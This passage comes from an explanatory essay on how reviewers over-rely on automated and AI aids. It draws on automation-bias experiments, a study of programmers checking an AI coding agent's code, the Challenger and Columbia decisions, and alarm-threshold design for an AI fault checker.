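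Eleven of the 88 participants followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not made all the necessary checks. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said that the flow of nitrogen was normal, as the diagnosis implied, when it was far too low. Only one of the eleven knew that the evidence contradicted the aid, and he could not give a clear reason for following the aid anyway. Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling the readings.

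Eleven people are too few to show how common each cause is, but the result still matters for review panels because checks are usually recorded with a tick or a signature. The five people who had opened every reading could honestly have ticked every box. Asking them to write down each value would probably have exposed most of the problem. In the invented chemical plant, a reviewer could open the cooling-water valve's data sheet, see "fails closed", and still approve a HAZOP row that relies on the valve failing open.

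### What people learn from a failure

In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, the aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave either five or twenty correct diagnoses before it was wrong again. Two of the 44 students who saw the early failure (4.5%) followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 (20.4%) who had not seen the aid fail before. All the students had received the same warning that the aid could fail, so the difference came from having seen it happen.

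The early failure also affected students' checking for longer than it affected their trust. In the longer sessions, students who experienced it made 97.4% of the necessary checks and the others made 92.0%, a gap that lasted the whole two hours. The first group's stated trust in the aid fell sharply after the failure but recovered over about twenty correct diagnoses. An organisation may therefore learn little about how its reviewers use an AI tool by asking how much they trust it.

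People seem to learn only about the kind of failure they have seen. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained two groups in 2008, with 23 students in the final analysis. During training, the diagnostic aid raised no alarm for two of ten faults in one group. It worked perfectly in the other group, which received only a warning. In the test, the aid missed the 10th and 13th faults and misdiagnosed the 14th.

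At the first missed alarm, 80% of the students who had only received a warning overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen missed alarms in training. By the second, the difference had almost disappeared (22% and 18%), presumably because the warned group had learned the same lesson from the first miss. But when the aid gave its wrong diagnosis, 74% of all participants followed it, with almost no difference between the groups.

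Avoiding omission errors takes a different habit from avoiding commission errors. To avoid an omission error, an operator has to look at the plant while the aid is silent. Students who had seen missed alarms did this more often, opening 19 readings a minute during quiet periods compared with 14 for the others. An operator avoids a commission error by checking the evidence after the aid gives a diagnosis. Students had no reason to learn this from missed alarms, because every diagnosis they had seen in training was correct. Both groups sampled only about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis.

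In an earlier experiment, the Berlin group had instead shown trainees wrong diagnoses. The trainees then checked diagnoses more carefully, but they did not look at the plant more often while the aid was silent. Bahner and colleagues consider this selectivity desirable in principle, because people should trust a system's reliable functions more than its unreliable ones. But it also means that people don't learn to guard against a kind of failure they have not yet met.

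The same thing could easily happen in a document review. A reviewer who discovers that an AI system made up the standby pump P-102 will probably look up equipment tags from then on, but that experience gives them no reason to check the electrical drawings for hazards that the worksheet omits. Training with seeded faults would therefore need to include both wrong rows and missing ones.

The commission errors in the Berlin experiments varied widely:

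| Experiment | Failures seen before the wrong diagnosis | Share who followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | Missed alarms | 74% |
| Manzey and colleagues, 56 students | None | 43% of those with an aid |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | None | 20% |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | One wrong diagnosis | 5% |

Only the two groups tested by Reichenbach and colleagues can be fairly compared, because the training and procedure differed between experiments. The range of results is a good reason not to quote any one figure as the rate at which people follow bad advice. The results also show that a warning alone gives weak protection, since every participant had received one.

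### The attention model

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research up to 2010 and proposed that automation complacency and automation bias overlap, with attention at the centre of both. Their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), attributes the problem to an interaction between the person, the situation and the automated system. Put together with the feedback loops that the Berlin group tested, the account runs as follows:

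1. A person uses an automated system that is reliable and has other tasks to do at the same time. Some people are more inclined than others to rely on it.
2. The person moves attention from the automated task to the tasks that seem to need it more.
3. The person either makes fewer checks or makes the same checks with less attention.
4. The system is usually right, so nothing goes wrong and the person saves effort. This rewards the shift of attention and makes it more likely next time, a process that some researchers call learned carelessness.
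5. Eventually the system is wrong, and the person misses a problem or follows bad advice. If the person discovers the error, trust falls and checking increases.

A design review differs most from a control room in the last step. In the Berlin simulation, the warning light stayed red after a wrong repair, so participants soon learned of their mistake. A panel that accepts a faulty HAZOP row may not learn of its mistake for years, and may never learn of it if the dangerous deviation doesn't occur. Accepting a bad row then feels the same as accepting a good one, so reviewers keep being rewarded for light checking and seldom discover the mistakes that would correct them.

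This account explains why people in the 1993 experiment caught failures when they had only one task, and why someone can open every necessary reading without taking any of them in. It also explains why urging people to pay attention has so little effect, because people whose attention has moved elsewhere often don't know it.

Reichenbach and colleagues, however, did not find that people make more commission errors after a long run of correct advice than after a short one, as they should if success steadily erodes checking. Among students who had seen no earlier failure, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after twenty. The habit may form within the first few successes, or it may take far longer than a two-hour session, and laboratory experiments cannot show the effects of months of use.

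Bahner and colleagues also found that people who made omission errors were no more likely than others to make commission errors. This is evidence against over-reliance being a general trait that a manager could screen for. A reviewer may watch closely for hazards the system missed and still accept hazards it identified wrongly.

The 2010 review concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices, that simple practice doesn't overcome it, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. This is compatible with the improvements described above, since errors can become much less common without being prevented entirely. Seeing one wrong diagnosis cut commission errors from 20% to 5%, but they still happened.

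### When checking less makes sense

In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Moray and Inagaki objected that the word "complacency" implies someone has done something wrong. If a source of information almost never fails, an ideal operator with several things to watch will look at it only occasionally, and will sometimes miss a failure without making a mistake. A missed failure is therefore not enough to establish complacency. A researcher has to compare how often the person checked with how often an ideal operator would have.

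The objection is serious for the early experiments, which mostly counted missed failures. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* models how efficiently people divide their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. In this model, the best checking strategy does not depend on how reliable the automation is. In earlier data, people using automation whose reliability was high and constant monitored less efficiently than they could have, by the model's measure. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency.

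The Berlin experiments partly answer the objection, because they compared each person's checks with a list of necessary ones. But the list contained the checks needed to be certain of a diagnosis, and some of those may not have been worth making. Some of the students' shortcuts look quite sensible. As the session went on, they opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, and kept opening the essential ones. They also skipped more checks where checking took the most work, making 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest. Mistakes had little consequence for them, since they received a flat payment of €70 and a wrong repair order meant a few more minutes of manual control.

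People may also check less to save time. Students whose aid carried out the repair identified faults in 21 seconds on average, compared with about 28 seconds for the other two versions, although all three gave the same diagnosis. They saved time mostly by skipping the test actions that the hardest diagnoses required. In a 2002 study by Lorenz and colleagues, people with a similarly powerful aid spent longer checking than people with a weaker one. The more powerful aid always waited for a fixed interval before acting, so nobody could finish sooner by approving quickly. Manzey and colleagues point out that the groups also differed in time pressure and practice, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the delay. Still, people seem likely to check less when approving lets them move on.

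Whether a check is worth making depends on four quantities:

- *c*, the cost of the check
- *p*, the chance that the item contains an error
- *d*, the chance that the check finds an error if there is one
- *L*, the loss if the error goes through

On average, the check saves *p* × *d* × *L*, so it pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose checking an AI-generated row takes two hours and finds 80% of errors, and 1% of rows contain one. If an undetected error would cost 100 hours of rework, the check saves 0.01 × 0.8 × 100 = 0.8 hours on average. It costs two hours, so a sensible reviewer skips it. If the error would cost 10,000 hours, the same check saves 80 hours on average and is clearly worth making. The break-even point is a loss of 250 hours. (Hours are a crude measure of harm when the loss could include lives, but they are enough to show how the answer depends on the stakes.)

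Each side of the argument is therefore right about some rows. A reviewer can reasonably skip the check on a row about a small leak into a drip tray, but not on one about a bursting vessel, even if the AI system is equally reliable on both.

The calculation also depends on who bears the loss. The reviewer must find two hours for the check today, in a full schedule, while the 10,000-hour loss would fall on the plant's owner, the operators or people living nearby, perhaps ten years later. If the reviewer would personally bear only 1% of that loss, their share is 100 hours, which is too little to justify the check when the system is rarely wrong. Even a diligent reviewer who understands the risk may therefore skip the check. Reminders to stay vigilant will probably do little, because workload and incentives still favour skipping it.

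The reviewer usually doesn't know the error rate either. A tool with a 1% error rate has about a 13% chance of producing 200 correct rows in a row, and a reviewer who sees such a run may wrongly conclude that the tool doesn't make mistakes. At the usual 95% level of confidence, 200 correct rows are consistent with an error rate as high as 1.5%. This assumes that the reviewer checked all 200. Rows that someone accepted without checking provide no evidence about the tool, so a reviewer who stops checking no longer learns how often it is wrong.

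The objection is weakest when people look without seeing. A busy person can have good reasons to leave a reading closed, but the students who opened every necessary reading and took in none of the contradictions spent most of the time a check takes and gained nothing from it. In the formula, their *c* stayed the same and their *d* fell towards zero. With 10,000 hours at stake, raising *d* from 40% to 80% adds an average of 40 hours to the value of each two-hour check. For severe hazards, then, improving the quality of the checks can be worth as much as doubling their number.

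### Supervising a coding agent

The aids in the cockpit and process-plant experiments gave a short warning or diagnosis. A language model can produce a whole piece of finished work, which takes longer to check and usually looks competent. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how 36 programmers supervised such work from an AI coding agent.

Each participant completed six short programming tasks in two rounds of three. The agent wrote the code, which had to pass an automatic test before the participant could hand it over. The experimenters explained that the test covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task, had an obvious defect that made the test fail for another, and had a silent defect for the third. Code with a silent defect passed the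 test but broke a less obvious requirement, so participants could find the problem only by reading the code, thinking about the requirements or trying other inputs. A licence chapter that passes a completeness check but describes the plant wrongly has a similar defect.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. A panel should therefore give little weight to a reviewer's stated confidence, at least when the tool's output looks finished.

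Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they fixed it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect after they found it, so the figures don't show that slower reading causes better detection. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably separate the people who found a defect from those who missed it.

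Interviews with 12 regular AI users before the experiment suggest how people stop checking. One person described checking the system's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others said they checked less when the stakes were low or time was short, which is much like weighing the effort of checking against the possible losses. Some did this knowingly, while others noticed only after something had gone wrong.

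The experiment also tested whether an obvious failure makes people more careful afterwards. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came straight after one with an obvious defect, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If the difference is real, the extra care lasted for about one task. The numbers are small, and only six people contributed to the second figure. Some tasks were also much harder than others, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

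In Berlin, by contrast, the students kept checking at a high rate for two hours after one early failure. This may be because they had seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis and then had to catch the same kind of error, whereas the programmers had seen a defect that the automatic test reported and then had to catch a silent one, which no test reported. People who see a test fail learn to look when a test fails, which doesn't help them catch a defect that passes. The programmers did improve after they saw the results of their first three tasks, including any silent defects they had missed. The share they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, though practice with the tasks may account for part of this gain.

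The experiment had no group that reviewed the same code believing a person had written it. The programmers might have missed as many defects in a colleague's work, so the results show how well people supervise an AI agent, but not how much the AI contributed to the missed defects. The participants were also mostly intermediate programmers working on short exercises, with no users who would suffer from a bad release.

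Skill in the subject made a clear difference. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If the same holds for safety analysis, an engineer who knows cooling systems will catch more faults in an AI-generated HAZOP than someone who has spent a year using the tool.

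## Why have engineering panels discounted faults that were put before them?

A panel can also dismiss a correct finding, which is the opposite mistake to over-reliance. Engineers warned managers about the problems that destroyed the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and both times the managers decided not to act. Neither decision involved AI. Poor charts and slides made the warnings easier to dismiss, but better ones would probably have helped less than people often claim, because the managers wanted proof of danger and the engineers could show only a serious risk.

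### The night before the Challenger launch

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was built from stacked segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. When a booster ignited, the pressure opened the joints slightly, and the rings had to fill the gap within a fraction of a second. If the primary ring, the one nearer the fuel, sealed too slowly, hot gas got past it, which engineers called blow-by. The gas could also burn away part of a ring, which they called erosion. If both rings failed, flame could escape through the side of the rocket.

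On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected temperatures below 30°F (−1°C) at launch the next morning. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal in time. At 5:45 pm, they raised this concern by telephone with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. According to testimony to the Presidential Commission that investigated the accident, Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, understood that Thiokol wanted a delay, but his superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought the engineers were only raising questions.

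A longer teleconference began at 8:45 pm, with charts that Thiokol had faxed. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal specialists, explained that cold would make the O-rings slower to seal. His main evidence was flight 51-C in January 1985, when the rings were at about 53°F, the coldest of any launch so far. Afterwards, engineers had found jet-black grease between the rings of two joints, over arcs of 80 and 110 degrees. Someone objected that flight 61-A also had blow-by, with its rings at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had much more of it. When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

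Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then presented the recommendation not to launch with O-rings below 53°F. This briefly stopped the launch. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, said he could not recommend launching, and George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he would not launch against the contractor's advice. But Hardy also said he was appalled, and Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, objected to what he saw as a new launch rule introduced the night before a launch.

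Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the break lasted about thirty. Boisjoly showed his photographs of the grease again and his colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint, but both gave up when they saw they were not getting through. Jerry Mason, Thiokol's most senior manager there, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to recommend launching. They reasoned that 0.125 inches of a ring could burn away and it would still seal, and that the secondary ring would hold if the primary did not. The 0.125-inch figure did not address the engineers' fear that a cold ring would not close the gap in time.

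When the teleconference resumed, Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Challenger launched the next morning and broke up after 73 seconds, killing all seven people on board.

### The flights without damage

When they discussed temperature, the managers compared only the flights on which O-rings had suffered damage, as the Presidential Commission found. Those flights were spread between 53°F and 75°F with no obvious pattern. The pattern appears only when the undamaged flights are there for comparison:

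| O-ring temperature | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

Suppose temperature made no difference, so that the seven damaged flights fell at random among the 24. The chance that they would include all four of the coldest is

7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21 ≈ 0.003,

or about 1 in 300. This exaggerates the strength of the evidence a little, because the investigators drew the line between cold and warm after seeing the data, but luck is still a poor explanation.

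In 1989, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used the flight record to estimate the risk. They fitted a logistic regression, which assumes that the log-odds of damage change in a straight line with temperature:

log(*q* ÷ (1 − *q*)) = *a* + *b* × temperature,

where *q* is the chance of damage and the data determine *a* and *b*. They then estimated the chance of a catastrophic joint failure. At 31°F, the temperature at launch, it was at least 13%. Waiting until 60°F would have reduced their estimate to 2%. No shuttle had flown with O-rings below 53°F, so the result for 31°F is a long extrapolation. It is good evidence that waiting was much safer, but weaker evidence for the figure of 13%. A University of Waterloo teaching note uses the paper to show the danger of judging a trend from only part of the data.

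### Would a better chart have stopped the launch?

Edward Tufte, who writes about the display of data, argued in his book *Visual Explanations* that a better chart would have stopped the Challenger launch. He complained that Thiokol's 13 charts never plotted damage against temperature and left out the temperatures of 22 of the 24 earlier launches. According to Vice's *Could Better Data Design Have Prevented Challenger*, he also objected that the engineers had arranged the data by launch date. Tufte drew a single plot of temperature against a damage score for each flight. Flight 51-C scored 11 and flight 61-A only 4, so 61-A, the warm flight, no longer looked like a strong counterexample to the link between cold and damage. With the right plot, he wrote, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather". Students still learn this account from textbooks such as LibreTexts'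 *Data Visualization*.

Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) replied that Tufte had misjudged what the engineers knew. Boisjoly had asked for the air temperatures at past launches in September 1985 and never received them. Even with those figures, the engineers would have had to calculate how cold the rings were. On flight 51-C, the air had warmed to 64°F by launch, but the rings were still at 53°F after days of cold weather. The engineers had ring temperatures for only two flights, 51-C and 61-A, and Tufte's plot combines these with air temperatures for the other flights. The later statistics have the same weakness if they used the same figures.

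Tufte had also criticised the engineers for concentrating on blow-by when erosion would have made a stronger case, since flight 61-A had no erosion. Robison and colleagues answer that blow-by was the real danger, because it showed that a ring had failed to seal. In early 1985, Thompson had tested how temperature affected the rings' ability to stay in contact with metal surfaces. He squeezed an O-ring between two metal plates, moved the plates slightly apart and timed how long the ring took to touch both again. The ring never lost contact at 100°F, but it lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for more than ten minutes at 50°F. Thiokol had estimated that the secondary ring had little chance of sealing after the first third of a second.

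The engineers also could not ask for what they wanted. According to Robison and colleagues, they believed that no shuttle should fly until someone had found and fixed the cause of the blow-by. NASA had decided in August 1985 to keep flying during the redesign, so the engineers had to name a minimum launch temperature instead. They chose 53°F, the lowest at which a shuttle had flown. This limit looked arbitrary because their own evidence from flight 61-A suggested that even 75°F was not entirely safe.

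Boisjoly was defending his own conduct in this reply, so it calls for some caution. But he had already testified in 1986 that he and Thompson had been trying for months to get more data on the rings' resilience. The reply is convincing about what the engineers could have drawn that evening. Tufte is still right that a comparison of all the flights would have been the best answer to the objection about flight 61-A, but somebody would have had to collect the temperatures weeks earlier, before the launch was in dispute.

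The evidence that evening was also mixed. Thiokol had fired full-size motors on the ground with rings at 47°F to 50°F, and the seals had held. Mulloy cited two laboratory tests in which a ring sealed at 30°F, although neither used a real joint. NASA officials later said that the engineers' data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. That description of the data was fair, but it didn't justify launching.

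### Proof that a launch is unsafe

Contractors normally had to convince NASA that their hardware was ready to fly. Lund testified that on this evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he noticed the change only days later. Brian Russell, another Thiokol engineer on the call, thought it was much like an ordinary readiness review. But Lund's account carries a lot of weight because he was the one who changed his recommendation.

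The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that nobody could have proved the joints would fail, because five of the six joints of this type held on the day. Under the usual rule, managers launch only if the evidence shows that the chance of disaster is below some very small limit. Under the reversed rule, they stop only if the evidence shows that disaster is almost certain. At the 13% chance of disaster estimated in 1989, an honest engineer would have had to say that Challenger would probably survive, so even a perfect chart of the risk would not have justified stopping the launch under the reversed rule. Yet a risk of one in eight is far more than anyone should accept for a launch that could wait for a warmer day.

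### The foam strike on Columbia

On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle's left wing. Engineers from NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team to work out whether the damage would matter during re-entry. Thermal tiles protected the wing's underside, and reinforced carbon panels protected its front edge.

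To estimate damage to the tiles, a Boeing engineer used a model called Crater, which predicts how deep a piece of debris will go. With the density of the debris and the properties of the tile fixed, the predicted depth is proportional to

*d* × (*L* ÷ *d*)^0.45 × (*V* − *V*\*)^(2/3),

where *d* and *L* are the diameter and length of the debris, *V* is its speed into the surface, and *V*\* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. For debris of the same shape and speed, doubling the diameter doubles the predicted depth. Anyone can enter any diameter and get an answer, but the model's limits for diameter were 0.4 to 2 inches, and the engineer entered 6. The tests behind the model used pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. The team's larger estimate of the foam was 1,920 cubic inches, which is 640 times as big.

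Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The team discounted this result, partly because the model had overestimated damage in the tests and partly because it did not account for a tougher layer at the bottom of each tile. The first reason is weak, because a model that overestimates the damage from a piece the size of a walnut may still underestimate the damage from one the size of a suitcase. The engineer who ran the model had used it only twice before and doubted whether it was suitable here, but did not consult more experienced colleagues.

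Boeing's engineers put the comparison on a slide and wrote in its title that the test data indicated "conservatism", meaning that the model errs on the safe side. In small type at the bottom, they noted that the flight condition was far outside the test data, and gave the two volumes. Someone who read only the title would have concluded the opposite of what the last lines implied. Tufte (2003), in *Columbia Accident Investigation Board*, commented that "serious analysis requires serious tools" when drawing attention to the slide, which the investigators reprinted in their report.

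A clearer slide would still have dealt with the wrong part of the wing. The foam had broken a carbon panel, and hot gas entered through the hole during re-entry on 1 February. Columbia broke up and its crew of seven died. For the carbon panels, the team had used a similar formula based on tests with small pieces of ice. It predicted a hole at impact angles above 15 degrees, and one of the team's scenarios had the foam hitting a panel at 21 degrees. The engineers judged that the panel would survive because foam is less dense than ice, but they never fully explained this assumption to the managers.

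The team wanted photographs of the wing in orbit, and managers refused. The CAIB, the board that investigated the accident, concluded that NASA had "inverted" the burden of proof, leaving the engineers to prove that there was a danger without the images they needed to prove it. The managers had also largely made up their minds. On 21 January, Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, said the foam was not really a factor during the flight because there was not much anyone could do about it. That day she also wrote that NASA's earlier rationale for continuing to fly after foam losses was "lousy then and still is". She was mainly concerned that a weak justification could delay the next launch.

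### What clearer wording could have fixed

Clearer wording helps most when nobody has asked for a decision. On the morning of the Challenger launch, ice covered much of the launch tower. Rocco Petrone, head of the shuttle division at Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told his managers at the launch site to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell felt it was not safe to launch. One of them, Robert Glaysher, told NASA that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Arnold Aldrich, who led the meeting, took this to mean a small extra risk, and noted that Glaysher had not asked him to stop the launch. The ice did not cause the accident. But if Glaysher had said that Rockwell felt it was not safe to launch, and added "we recommend that you do not launch", Aldrich could not have misunderstood him.

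Better wording can also make hidden uncertainty clear. The Columbia slide could have begun, "The foam was up to 640 times larger than anything we have tested, so we do not know whether the tiles survived." But writers can highlight only the uncertainties they recognise, and nobody writing that headline would have thought to mention the carbon panels.

Stating the severity of a fault helps mainly people who do not already know it. In one of his charts that evening, Boisjoly warned of "a higher probability of no secondary seal capability", which does not convey that the crew could die. But he had already written to Thiokol's management in July 1985, in a memo reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, that the company risked "losing a flight along with all the launch pad facilities". Lund had written that a leak would be catastrophic. These people would have learned nothing new from plainer charts.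 Plainer charts might have made a difference higher up, where William Lucas, the director of Marshall, heard at 5 am only that some Thiokol staff had been concerned about the weather and that the matter was settled. Seventeen years later, the CAIB found the same problem at NASA. As information moved up the hierarchy, people shortened and simplified it until weak warnings disappeared.

An engineer cannot make up for missing records by describing a fault clearly. The booster managers did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so senior managers could not see a trend in the system that tracked anomalies from flight to flight. In December 1985, Marshall asked Thiokol to close old problem reports, and Thiokol requested closure of the erosion problem while its engineers were still looking for a fix. Marshall staff marked it closed five days before the Challenger launch, and Mulloy later called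 the closure a mistake. Before the Columbia accident, NASA entered foam strikes in its problem database only if managers had declared them anomalies, and managers had declined to do so for a strike in October 2002. An engineer who searched either system would have found too few cases.

Clear wording also does not give authority to the person who brings a warning. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, argued against launching during the break in the teleconference and again after it. He said plainly that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a launch outside the conditions the motor was qualified for. NASA's managers told him that the decision was not his concern and that they would pass his points on as advice. When they telephoned Aldrich that night about the weather in the booster recovery area, they did not mention the O-rings.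 Neither Aldrich nor Jesse Moore, who headed NASA's space flight programme, knew before the launch that Thiokol had objected. Columbia's Debris Assessment Team had a similar problem, because NASA never gave it the formal status that would have placed it under the shuttle managers' own procedures. An AI system's finding starts with even less standing than McDonald's warning, so it depends on a panel member who is willing to take it up and has the authority to stop the decision.

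## How should an AI system report a fault?

An AI system should report few enough faults for the panel to check them all, cite evidence for each one that a reviewer can look up, and list what it did not examine. Much of the research behind this advice concerns alarms in cockpits and control rooms, a simpler case in which a machine signals that something may be wrong and a person decides whether to act. Clear wording also matters, but a panel that has already checked fifty false findings will probably read the next one carelessly.

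### Where to set the threshold

Suppose an AI checker examines 1,000 design items, 10 of which are faulty. It scores each item for how suspicious it looks and flags those above a threshold. With a low threshold, it might flag 90% of the faulty items and 5% of the sound ones, compared with 70% and 1% with a high threshold.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults flagged | 9 | 7 |
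| Sound items flagged | about 50 | about 10 |
| Share of flags that are real | 15% | 41% |
| Real faults missed | 1 | 3 |
| Share of unflagged items with a fault | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Someone who hears that the checker "detects 90% of faults" could easily assume that a flag is 90% likely to be real, when the true figure is 15%. Sound items outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on them produces more false flags than true ones. In general, the share of flags that are real is

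*h* × *b* ÷ (*h* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)),

where *h* is the share of faulty items that the checker flags, *f* is the share of sound items that it flags, and *b* is the base rate, meaning the share of all items that are faulty.

At the low threshold, 67% of the flags would be real on a hurried first draft with 100 faults in 1,000 items, but fewer than 2% would be real on a mature design with a single fault. A trial with many seeded faults also raises the base rate, so it can make a checker's flags look far more trustworthy than they will be in normal use.

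Moving the threshold does not make the checker any better at telling faulty items from sound ones. Signal detection theory measures that ability as

*d*′ = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*),

where *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. In this example *d*′ is about 2.9 at both thresholds, so the two rows of results could easily come from one tool. Only a better model or better documents would reduce misses and false alarms together.

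At the low threshold, the system finds two more faults but raises about 40 more false flags. If a reviewer needs half an hour to dismiss each false flag, finding each extra fault takes about ten hours, which is worthwhile if the fault could burst a vessel. This assumes that reviewers check every flag. If they checked a random three-quarters of the flags at the low threshold, they would find 6.75 faults on average, slightly fewer than the seven they would find by checking all 17 flags at the high one. The best threshold therefore depends on how reviewers respond to false alarms.

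### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes compliance, which means acting on an alarm, from reliance, which means taking no precautions while there is no alarm. Reviewers who comply too much act on false alarms (commission errors), and those who rely too much miss faults the system didn't flag (omission errors). "Over-reliance" is a looser term that covers too much of either.

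In principle, compliance, or a reviewer's willingness to act on alarms, should depend on the share of alarms that are real. False alarms would then reduce compliance, because a reviewer who opens fifty flagged drawings and finds no faults stops opening them. Reliance, or willingness to leave unflagged items unchecked, should depend on the share of those items that are sound. Misses would reduce reliance, because a reviewer who finds a fault the checker missed has a reason to start searching the unflagged items again.

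Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested this with 56 students in a simulated chemical plant. The students ordered chemicals while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. They could not inspect the containers themselves. In every group, the system caught 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied only how common faulty containers were, so the share of alarms that were correct ranged from 10% in one group to 90% in another.

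When half or fewer of the alarms were real, 16 of 35 students ignored more than 90% of them, a pattern researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Another 16 responded to some alarms, and three responded to nearly all. When 70% or 90% of alarms were real, 16 of 21 students responded to nearly all of them.

In an earlier experiment, *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that about 90% of people matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were real, so that if 30% were real, they responded to roughly 30%. This is a poor way to find faults. At the low threshold, reviewers who did this would follow up a random 15% of the flags and find 1.4 faults on average. At the high threshold, they would follow up 41% and find 2.9. They would therefore find about twice as many faults at the high threshold, even though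 the checker itself detects fewer.

Ignoring the alarms was fairly sensible for the students, because they gained two points for a right decision, lost two for a wrong one, and had no way to tell a real alarm from a false one. A review panel, by contrast, can check the drawing, and missing a fault is usually far worse for it than making an unnecessary check. When Manzey and colleagues let 80 other students look at the underlying data, the cry-wolf effect became much smaller. It stayed small in another experiment where checking took more effort, but a heavier workload from other tasks did affect the result. A panel is therefore less likely to ignore a checker's flags if it has easy access to the evidence and enough time to look at it.

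The students' reliance followed Meyer's account. As long as at least 86% of the unflagged containers were good, they relied completely on the absence of an alarm, even in the group where nine alarms in ten were false. But Manzey and colleagues cite several other studies in which false alarms weakened reliance as well as compliance, so the evidence on this point is mixed.

An alert can be more useful when it errs toward false alarms rather than misses. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), had student pilots steer while watching for aircraft on a collision course. The pilots judged conflicts more accurately and steered better with an alert that gave four false alarms for every miss than with one that gave equal numbers of each. But roughly half of the approaching aircraft were real threats, and even the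 alert prone to false alarms was right 42 times out of 58 (72%). The result therefore gives little support to using a checker whose flags are real 15% of the time.

### Alarms that show a likelihood

A checker can use both thresholds. It would label the 17 flags above the high threshold "probable faults", of which 41% are real. The other 42 or so would be "possible faults", of which two, or about 5%, are real.

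Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014), tested an alarm of this kind with 60 people in a similar simulated plant. Half had an ordinary alarm that showed either red or green. The others had an alarm with an extra amber level for containers that were possibly faulty. Both alarms gave the same total number of alerts.

When nobody could check the containers, people with the ordinary alarm responded to about 70% of the red lights, while people with the three-level alarm responded to 99% of them and to 31% of the amber lights. The three-level group made fewer wrong decisions and got more of their other work done.

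When people could check the alarms, both groups made equally few wrong decisions, but the group with the three-level alarm still got more of their other work done, partly because they acted on 63% of the red lights without checking them. This saves time in quality control, but two of the 16 red lights were false, and in a safety review the same habit would lead to commission errors.

Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from a third alert level. Perhaps the middle alert gave pilots too little information. They had to avoid any aircraft passing within three miles, and the middle alert covered aircraft passing at three or four miles. About half of these were real conflicts, so pilots still had to look at each one.

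The main danger for a panel is that reviewers will ignore the lower level, as people ignored most of the amber lights. But the two real faults among the 42 possible ones could be the worst in the design. A checker should therefore rank its findings by likelihood multiplied by possible loss. A possible fault that could burst a vessel then comes before a probable one that would spill a little water into a drip tray.

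### Alarms and indicators at Three Mile Island

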